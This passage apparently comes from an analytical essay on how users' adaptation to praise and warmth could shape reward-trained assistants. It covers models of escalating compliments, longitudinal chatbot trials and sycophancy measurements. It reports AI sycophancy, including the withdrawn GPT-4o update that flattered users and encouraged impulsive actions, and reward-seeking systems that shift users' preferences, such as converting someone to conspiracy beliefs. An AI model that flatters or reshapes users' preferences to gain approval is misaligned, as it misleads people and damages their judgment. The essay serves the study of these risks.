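One extra unit of warmth gains $s$ points now. It also raises her adaptation level by $\alpha$ in the next session, by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the one after, and by progressively less after that. In *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) derive the same sequence for people's spending. With $s = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra unit lowers the score by 0.1 points in the next session, then 0.09, then 0.081. Over an endless series of sessions, these losses add up to one point, which cancels the initial gain.

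Most reinforcement learning systems give later rewards less weight. If each session counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, the share of the benefit that remains is

$$1 - \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,j}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^{j-1} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha}$$

| Weight on each later session ($\gamma$) | Share left if she adapts slowly ($\alpha = 0.1$) | Share left if she adapts fast ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
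|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 2% |

Suppose an extra unit of warmth adds one point to today's reward but makes the compliment less believable, which subtracts half a point. A system that maximizes only today's reward still adds the warmth. With $\gamma = 0.95$, slow adaptation reduces the unit's value from one point to 0.34, so the system leaves it out and gives milder praise.

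Such a system would also put more effort into qualities that people do not get used to. If the applicant never adapts to accuracy, a unit of accuracy keeps its full value, and the system should give up almost three units of warmth to gain one of accuracy. *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* describes the opposite pattern in household budgets, where people who ignore adaptation spend too much on things they will get used to and too little on basics such as food and friendship. It is uncertain whether accuracy is more like a new car, which people get used to, or more like friendship, which they get used to less.

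A far-sighted assistant would sometimes make its compliments stronger over time, however. Suppose it will have only three sessions with the applicant and has one compliment for each, with strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Her adaptation level starts at 0, and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the compliments get stronger, she rates them 1, 1.5 and 1.75, or 4.25 in total. If they get weaker, she rates them 3, 0.5 and −0.75, or 2.75 in total. Baucells and Sarin find that the best spending plan for someone who adapts also rises over time, and Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments even when the total was smaller. The advantage depends partly on there being a last session, after which a high standard does no harm, and most users never tell an assistant when they plan to leave.

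Competition also weakens the incentive to limit praise. If the applicant does half her writing with a rival assistant, half of the disappointment caused by today's extravagant praise lowers the rival's ratings. A company that counts only its own ratings would then keep 67 percent of the benefit of extra warmth instead of 34 percent.

Pairwise comparisons would remove any reason for an assistant to limit its praise. They don't record how accustomed the user has become to compliments, so a reward model trained on them does not give later compliments lower scores. Even if a system used that reward model to plan a thousand sessions ahead, the predicted reward for each extra unit of warmth would not shrink.

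### Adapted people have to rate again

The applicant's boredom can affect training only if somebody collects her ratings after it sets in. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, distinguish between judging each output by the person's preferences at that moment and judging all outputs by her preferences at the start. They suggest that training a reward model once and then optimizing it may amount to using her preferences at the start. If all the ratings come from the applicant's first day, her thirtieth compliment gets the same score as her first, so her later boredom doesn't push the assistant toward stronger, newer or milder outputs.

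Judging a system by current preferences also has a danger, because the system can earn more reward by changing the judge's preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system loses 100 points when it first shows Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes, but gains 100 points each time it shows them after he comes to believe them. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Lowering the applicant's standards is less rewarding in the illustration, because with $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, withholding one unit of warmth today loses one point and brings back only 0.66 points later.

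Most training falls between a single day's ratings and a constant stream. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explains that developers usually pool everyone's preferences into one reward model, and typically have to collect new data and retrain when preferences change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) notes that standard methods assume a constant reward, so real changes in preference look like errors in the data. Suppose half the ratings come from newcomers, who choose the warmer answer 88 percent of the time, and half from desensitized users, who choose it 73 percent of the time. The pooled figure is about 81 percent, and the reward model learns a lead of 1.4 points for the warmer answer, which is too small for the newcomers and too large for the desensitized users.

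Adaptation could still cause escalation from one release to the next. Suppose users get fully used to the current version before the developer collects new comparisons. With the curve that levels off and the fixed drawback of 0.3 points, their favorite compliments will be 1.2 units warmer than the current ones. Training on their choices produces a warmer version, and once they get used to that, the next version is 1.2 units warmer again.

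The loop could also run much faster. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trained a small language model continually on its conversations. After 50 interactions, the model was beating its original version in more than 85 percent of comparisons on the user's preference. When the researchers reversed that preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, the model soon dropped its old style and adopted the new one. A real user would get bored more gradually than that, and a system that learns this quickly could keep up.

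People's comparisons change over time even when no assistant is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the questions over three to five sessions within two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the question. That alone does not show that anyone's preferences changed, because in the Bradley–Terry model someone with a constant 2-point preference still picks the other option 12 percent of the time.

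The study has better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and a person's models differed more when the sessions were further apart. Some people seemed to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. If raters of an assistant did the same, they might eventually ignore warmth or accuracy entirely, an extreme form of desensitization.

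The table sets out when adaptation would push an assistant in each direction.

| Push toward | What happens to people | What the training does |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger outputs | Their standard rises, and strong outputs gain an advantage over mild ones as a result | Collects new ratings from adapted people and gives little weight to later sessions |
| Newer outputs | They tire of familiar outputs more than of others | Collects new ratings from people who have seen the familiar outputs often |
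| Milder outputs | Their standard rises, and strong outputs have a drawback | Uses ratings that fall as the standard rises and gives a lot of weight to later sessions |

### What happens to simulated users

Researchers have built more elaborate models of people whose preferences change, mostly to study recommender systems, which choose the next song or video for a user. Curmei and colleagues simulated users who rated items from a fixed catalog of up to 5,000. Each item and each user's preferences had a position in a space of features, and users tended to rate an item higher the closer it lay to the direction of their preferences. After each recommendation, the preferences moved according to the psychological effect the researchers were testing.

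Their version of hedonic adaptation is closer to a set point than to a rising standard. The user's preferences drift back to a fixed baseline, whatever the system recommends. If Alice's baseline is to dislike sports, she returns to disliking them however many matches she watches. This drift makes other preference changes smaller and produces no escalation. The illustration with compliments differs because $a$ follows whatever the assistant does, and because a warmer compliment is always available, while a catalog of songs has no equivalent of going from 5 to 19.5.

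Curmei and colleagues simulate something like a rising standard in another model, which they call operant conditioning. The user compares each rating with a weighted average of her past ratings. Her taste moves toward an item that does better than expected and away from one that does worse. They acknowledge that this baseline is closer to research on adaptation than to classic work on conditioning.

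When the system always recommended the item with the highest predicted rating, the user liked it more each time, so the system kept recommending it. Eventually her expectations caught up, and a small random disappointment turned her against the item. Because her expectations fell more slowly than her enjoyment, each further recommendation disappointed her more, and she ended up with almost no preferences. After a while her expectations dropped far enough for something else to surprise her, and the cycle began again.

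If users behaved like this, an assistant would cycle through styles instead of growing steadily warmer. But Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed, and they did not test the simulations against data from a real recommender. They also suspect that the formula overstates the effect of disappointments.

*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* suggests that escalation and variety can occur together. Baucells and Sarin combine a rising standard with satiation that wears off. When a person can choose between two goods and decide how much to consume, the best plan alternates between them while the amounts increase. Their model also includes an interaction that the formula for the applicant leaves out. Only consumption above a person's standard causes satiation, so someone used to a lot of something can enjoy more of it before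 tiring. Their example is a classical music lover who can listen all day, while a beginner soon tires. A user accustomed to constant praise might likewise tolerate more of it than a newcomer, even if each compliment gives her little pleasure.

A newer model of advertising gives a reason to expect a limit on repetition. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, assume that each additional ad brings a smaller gain in interest and that every earlier ad adds some annoyance, which fades with time. If a company shows $n$ ads at times $t_1$ to $t_n$, the total reward is

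$$\sum_{i} B(i) \;-\; c\sum_{j<i} \delta^{\,t_i - t_j}$$

Here $B(i)$ is the gain from the $i$th ad, $c$ is the strength of the annoyance, and $\delta$ determines how slowly it fades. Every pair of ads adds to the annoyance. Going from ten ads to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, so as more ads are shown within a fixed period, the annoyance eventually outweighs the gains.

The best timing depends on $\delta$. The company should space the ads almost evenly if annoyance fades quickly, and put more of them at the very beginning and the very end if it fades slowly. For compliments, a model like this would give the best number per month and a schedule. It would give no reason to make them stronger, because all the ads in the model are identical.

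Curmei and colleagues also show how good ratings and variety can hide an unwelcome change in users' tastes. In one simulation, users came to like whatever they saw, as in the mere exposure effect. The researchers compared an ordinary recommender, which picked items with high predicted ratings more often, with one that recommended only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. The second recommender did worse for users with fixed tastes, but achieved higher ratings and more variety when tastes could change. It did so by repeatedly shifting the user's taste around the catalog, and a developer who looked only at ratings and variety would have chosen it.

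## What happens when people use an assistant for weeks

To find out whether people get used to a warm assistant, researchers have to give real people one for several weeks and keep asking how they like it, because a simulated user tires of a song only according to a rule a programmer has written. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this with about 2,000 British adults and controlled how warm each person's chatbot was. The trial gives the most direct evidence so far that pleasure in an assistant's warmth fades, but it doesn't show what people would have liked instead.

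### Setting the warmth of a chatbot

The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. At one extreme it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. At the other it was cold and formal.

To control this they used a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it processes text. They collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then searched for numbers that made the first kind of reply more likely when added and the second kind more likely when subtracted. If $A$ is the activity in one layer of the model and $v$ is the vector, the steered model works with

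$$A + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose. At a dose of 0 the model, Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In an earlier test with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, while its replies stayed about as coherent. Without that check, people might have disliked a strong dose only because it garbled the text.

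Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. When simulated users asked chatbots to change their manner halfway through a conversation, those with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also changed easily, so the main comparison is between the two positive doses of steering and the two negative ones.

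Besides changing the model's friendliness, the vector changed its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5. People with a warm chatbot therefore got jokes, claimed feelings and a lot of agreement together, and the trial cannot show which of these they got used to.

### Twenty conversations

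Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, always at the same dose. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on three scales: "dislike" to "like", "boring" to "engaging", and "unhelpful" to "helpful".

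Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. But the gap in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Engagingness ratings fell by about 3.2 points (0.17 a session) for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by about 3.6 (0.19 a session) for the relationship-avoiding ones. So slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the relationship-avoiding chatbots rather than tiring of the relationship-seeking ones.

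The helpfulness ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed by only 0.2 points, and the difference did not clearly change over the month. This fits research on life events, where feelings tend to fade sooner than judgments. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the warm chatbots' pleasantness but continued to find them about as useful as before.

Judgments of usefulness were less steady when compared by topic. At first, people who discussed personal matters rated their chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy did. That advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, which would leave the personal group about 1.6 points behind by the end. Their helpfulness ratings fell even faster, by 0.28 points a session relative to the policy group, or about 5 points over the month. One possible reason is that people, who chose their topics from a menu of 25, raised their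 most pressing problems in the first week and needed less advice in the fourth.

Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to any of the three ratings, and the warm chatbots lost their appeal with or without it.

People found a moderate dose of warmth most engaging, with ratings peaking at 0.5 and lower at 1. Typical models released in 2025 sit below that peak, at about 0.3. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at high doses to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through things may cause a similar unease. As in the compliment example, warmth had a drawback that grew with the dose.

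In that example, someone who got used to warm praise came to prefer still warmer praise. The trial showed no sign of this. Over the sessions, the fitted ratings of higher doses fell steadily relative to those of lower doses, so the best-liked dose, if anything, became milder. But each person received only one dose, so someone who had got used to 0.5 might still have chosen 1 if she had seen both.

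### Adaptation, boredom or a stricter scale

Boredom with the study probably doesn't explain why ratings of the warm chatbots fell. Everyone had the same routine of chats and questionnaires, so boredom should have lowered the ratings of cold chatbots too, but those went up. The two trends almost cancel out, so people didn't find their chatbots less engaging overall. About 91 percent of the people who started reached the final session, and the share was similar at every dose of warmth. People were probably still a little bored, because they felt less stirred up by the conversations as the month went on, whichever chatbot they had.

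Because participants were randomly assigned to doses, the difference between the two groups' trends must come from the chatbots. The trend within one group is weaker evidence because, by the twentieth session, it was later in the year and participants had more practice talking to a chatbot. Either change could have raised or lowered the ratings.

Loss of novelty is harder to rule out and may be part of what happened. A chatbot that jokes and claims to have feelings is more surprising than a formal one, so it has more novelty to lose. Its users' adaptation level may have risen, or they may have become sated with the same few jokes. The ratings of the cold chatbots support a shift in adaptation level, since the theory predicts that a low level of warmth will come to seem normal just as a high one does. But those ratings would also fit the mere exposure effect. Researchers could distinguish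 satiation from a shift in adaptation level by giving people a break or a chatbot that is equally warm in a different way. Either should restore the pleasure if people were only sated.

The remaining possibility is rescaling, in which users of lively chatbots come to demand more before they call one "engaging". Each person rated only one chatbot and never went back to an old conversation, so the ratings alone cannot show whether this happened. The helpfulness ratings help a little, because if people had become stricter graders in general, and more so with a warm chatbot, the comparison of helpfulness should have changed too.

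Mood ratings are better evidence of adaptation, because a stricter idea of what counts as engaging would not lower them. People who discussed personal matters rated their mood before and after each conversation. On average, warm chatbots left them feeling about 2.5 points better than cold ones did, but this benefit also faded. After adjusting for mood beforehand, mood after a conversation fell by 0.12 points per session with a warm chatbot and by 0.04 with a cold one. The decline with cold chatbots was too small to distinguish from no change. People may have changed how they used the mood scale too, but explaining these results without any real fading would require two separate changes of scale, both larger among users of warm chatbots, so adaptation is the simpler explanation.

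The effect is small, though. The warm chatbots lost about three points out of 100 in a month and were still more engaging than the cold ones at the end.

### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but they can also want something without liking it much, as when a man checks his phone forty times a day and enjoys hardly any of it. In severe cases, such as drug abuse and gambling, people keep pursuing something that harms them and that they like less and less. In milder cases, the habit merely takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

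The distinction between liking and wanting matters for training because a rating of how pleasant a reply was mostly reflects liking, while a return visit may reflect wanting. If users still want something they no longer enjoy, a developer who counts return visits could keep rewarding it.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking people every Friday whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, which they call separation distress. The table compares it with some of the other measures, all on scales from 0 to 100.

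| Measure | Average lead of relationship-seeking chatbots | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 | No clear change |
| Sad that the conversations are over | 6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Shrank |

Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster at higher doses. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose their chatbot for good, so they may not have been growing more attached week by week. The word "finished" in the question had also changed meaning, because in the first three weeks it meant only until Monday.

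At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44 percent did it anyway. They had reported much more sadness than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses, but they were also fairly common with the coldest chatbot, so warm and cold chatbots did not clearly differ overall. About 16 percent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterward, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses.

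People might say goodbye to a chatbot merely out of politeness, since many say please and thank you to machines. To check, the researchers ran a separate study in which 1,506 other people had a single session with a chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those who completed the month of conversations may have been more dutiful or fonder of chatbots to begin with.

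People randomly assigned to use a warm chatbot showed another sign of wanting. After a month, they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than people assigned to a cold one. In the single-session study, the same comparison showed no clear difference a month later.

To see if wanting and liking diverged in individuals, the researchers checked whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month.

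| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23 percent of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. The figure is less alarming than it looks because it depends only on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking barely fell and whose sadness barely rose. It is also lower than we would expect if liking and wanting were unrelated. Liking fell for 41 percent of people and wanting rose for 68 percent, so about 28 percent would have shown both by chance. This suggests that liking and wanting tended to move together.

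Most of the 23 percent who showed this pattern would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discuss personal matters with a warm chatbot are compared with people who debate policy with a cold one. Because the assignment was random, this is fair evidence that warmth contributes something.

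It is not always a bad sign when people miss something they no longer enjoy, as they would miss central heating. Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. They worry because people felt less understood as the weeks passed and got no measurable benefit from the conversations.

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social ties. The difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots was zero, and the data rule out a benefit or harm of more than about 0.05 standard deviations. Social health did not clearly differ either. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100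 people down about two places. Compared with the single-session group, the people who discussed personal matters were no worse off, while those who debated policy were slightly better off. This comparison was not randomized, but it suggests that people who talked about their troubles missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. The trial showed that a chatbot's warmth did not improve people's health, but it had no group that avoided chatbots altogether, so it can't show whether chatbots in general have an effect.

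### Fading and growing attachment in other studies

In 2021 the Dutch researchers Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis published a study of 118 people who had seven conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that predates large language models. After each conversation, people reported less intimacy, less attraction to the chatbot and a poorer interaction than before. Most of the participants were students who talked to it every other day, according to Tilburg University. Many of them may have discovered how little it could do. By contrast, *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* followed 25 users of Replika, an AI companion app, through interviews over 12 weeks at about the same time and found that relationships formed gradually, though at very different speeds.

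Studies of newer chatbots mostly find that people grow closer to them, at least at first. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it each day and found it more competent and useful, but they did not find its replies more appropriate. These trends were the same whether or not the chatbot drew on personal information. Five days may be too short for anyone to tire of a chatbot, since the yogurt experiment showed that people's liking for an unfamiliar thing can grow for a week.

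In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) spaced the conversations further apart, asking 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk once a week to a plain chatbot the researchers had built. At first people saw it quite differently from their own companion, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. With a week between conversations, satiation had little chance to build up. Also, about a quarter of the participants had left by the fourth week, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the new chatbot.

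Dropout is also a problem in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 89 people to discuss social and emotional matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used technology as usual. Over five weeks, attachment to the AI rose by about 33 percentage points among the active users. But a quarter of the original participants quit, and people who were getting bored had the most reason to. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, because the active users rated their assigned chatbot and the others rated AI in general.

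Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the British trial. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. The chatbot users discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks. People with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood over time, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. In the British trial, people felt less understood over time at every dose. The results may differ because these participants talked to the chatbot every other day, while the British participants did so every weekday. The topics may also matter, since half of the British participants were arguing about government policy. Neither study tested these explanations.

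The two trials' results differ less on pleasure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people's mood after a conversation stayed flat or slipped a little over the three weeks, even as they felt increasingly understood.

Getting used to a sycophantic chatbot may also make people less satisfied with their real social interactions. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated this satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one, though they saw other people just as much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge human company. Brickman and his colleagues proposed the same kind of contrast for lottery winners, who seemed to enjoy ordinary pleasures such as breakfast less after their win. The effect on social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory,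 so the finding needs repeating.

Other trials found little fading and little attachment. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the last day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. One would expect the opposite if companion chatbots reliably made people want them more.

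### What continued use shows

In trials that pay people to take part, how much they use an assistant is a poor guide to how much they enjoy it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and hardly changed. The researchers had asked for at least five minutes a day, so most people were probably just doing what they had agreed to. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, and becoming lonely may have led them to use it more.

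*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied people who used chatbots without being paid to. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of these had stopped using the site. Those who used it heavily at the start were more likely to have continued, and they later used chatbots more for companionship. So a bond with a chatbot can last well beyond a month. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, which could mean that people kept wanting to use chatbots without benefiting, or that unhappy people turned to them for comfort. The researchers did not reach the other 743 people, and those who had tired of the site may have been less willing to answer a survey about it.

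People can also stop using an assistant without tiring of it. Some of the companion users interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) had turned to AI during a difficult period and stopped when it was over. Others had come to use it less but still felt a bond. One had created a character to help her learn a new job in healthcare and ended up calling it a friend. A developer who looked only at visits would see use fall in the first two cases and rise in the third, but would learn little about how much anyone enjoyed the conversations.

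Shorter messages are just as ambiguous. In a two-week study of a conversational agent, *PAIR* (2026) found that people's messages got about 4 percent shorter each day, or more than 40 percent shorter overall. Yet people rated the agent as more helpful in the second week than in the first, and their ratings of its warmth showed no reliable trend. One participant had learned to get to the point in as few words as possible, while another wrote less because the advice had become repetitive. If the job applicant's messages shrink from a paragraph to a line, she may be bored with the assistant, or she may have learned that it needs less detail.

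## Stronger, newer or neither: the record of approval-trained assistants

In the British trial, the warmth of each person's chatbot stayed constant for a month. But companies keep releasing new versions of their assistants, trained partly on new feedback. If users' fading reactions affect that training, assistants should have changed in a recognizable way from one version to the next, and experienced users and newcomers should want different things.

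### What each explanation predicts

Suppose people's standards rise as they get used to warmth, which gives strong praise an advantage. The job applicant should then prefer stronger compliments on day thirty than she did on day one, and people who have used assistants for years should prefer warmer answers than newcomers do. Each new model should be warmer than the last, because the people rating it have got used to the one before.

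If people tire of particular phrases instead, styles should change without becoming more intense. "Thoughtful and unusually clear" might be replaced by jokes one year and dry understatement the next. Heavy users should be the first to complain about the current habit.

Assistants could also become warmer without hedonic adaptation, because newcomers already prefer the warmer of two answers. Training may even make assistants too warm, because the reward model's training data included few extremely warm answers. This over-optimization gives no reason to expect experienced users to want stronger praise than newcomers do.

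If each new model were warmer than the last, either users' rising standards or over-optimization could explain it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to compare experienced users with new ones.

### Warmer models, but no steady rise in flattery

Kirk and colleagues, who ran the British trial, also gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 1.21. Because GPT-4.1 graded both old and new models, the rise can't be due to human raters changing their standards.

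Several possible explanations for why models are so sociable do not depend on users having got used to anything. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible, but they did not test this. Companies may have decided to sell friendlier products and written the training examples accordingly. If newer models write longer answers, they also have more room for jokes and personal questions. GPT-4.1 may also favor the style of models from its own generation.

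Flattery has not risen in the same way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. They wrote two messages for each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, one for each way a user might be leaning. The replies showed no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time.

Comparisons within one company's models don't show a steady rise either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models, whose average sycophancy scores were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The difference between the first and third generations was not statistically significant. Anthropic's own audit, cited in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), scored Claude Opus 5 at 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 at 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

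If people got used to approval and demanded more of it, flattery should probably have risen along with warmth. But companies now test for sycophancy and try to reduce it, so the lack of a trend in released models is weak evidence about what training on ratings alone would have produced.

### What one round of ratings can do

The best evidence for over-optimization comes from ratings that people gave before most of them used language models regularly. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tuned a small language model on ratings that 1,500 people had given in 2023 for the PRISM dataset. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to tuned and untuned versions without knowing which was which. Only 5.3 percent of the 530 had been using language models daily when they gave the original ratings, and 19.4 percent had never used one.

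The returning participants rated the two tuned versions 4.3 and 5.8 points out of 100 higher than the ordinary model. On a scale from 1 to 10, an AI grader also scored the tuned versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year across 100 models, and at that rate the same increase would take about eight months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders. Still, a single round of training on feedback from mostly inexperienced raters was enough to make a model noticeably warmer.

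People rewarded more than warmth. The tuned versions also wrote longer replies, which people liked. After adjusting for length, ratings rose more with concrete, tailored answers than with flattery. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

Training on ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several open models and concluded that most of it arises before preference training, while the model is learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two behaviors in 13 model versions from five families. The models already deferred to claims in the prompt before any assistant training, but the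 tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected appeared mostly after that training had begun.

These results seem to conflict with the PRISM-X experiment, in which preference training increased sycophancy. The studies used different preference data and different measures, and either could explain the disagreement. A new model might be more flattering than the last because its developer chose different example answers, even if the ratings had not changed.

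### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, safe and helpful and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

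The usual tests did not catch the problem, and OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not include one for sycophancy. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and it changed the model's written instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

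OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when users' reactions look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and planned to let users choose among several default personalities.

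The episode fits over-optimization better than it fits rising standards. Flattery increased sharply in one update, and the first people to try the update liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days, before users had much time to get used to the flattery and want something stronger. But the clicks came from ChatGPT's existing users, some of whom may already have been used to warm replies. OpenAI does not say whether long-term users clicked differently from newcomers. It also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

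### Do experienced users want more?

By 2025, the returning PRISM participants had become much more experienced with language models, and 32.3 percent used them daily. Yet when Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92 percent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Only requests for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent of participants.

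Their statements are a limited test of adaptation, because the applicant could ask for "a friendly assistant" in both years even if replies had to be much warmer in the second to seem friendly to her. These more experienced people still preferred a model tuned on ratings from 2023, which is more informative than their statements. Their tastes had not reversed, but the result does not show whether they wanted more warmth than before.

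Conlon and Schwardmann tested the demand for stronger flattery more directly. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, sometimes after talking to an ordinary chatbot and sometimes to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely to do so, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker.

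Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred validating assistants and trusted them more. The results are compatible if people enjoy some validation but dislike larger amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already offer about as much as users want. Similarly, people in the British trial liked moderate warmth best, and the level they preferred fell, if anything, over the month.

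Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that frequent users are easier to sway. On average, talking to the chatbot moved people away from the choice they had been leaning toward, and this effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly. But this result is about influence, and someone can enjoy lavish praise without being swayed by it.

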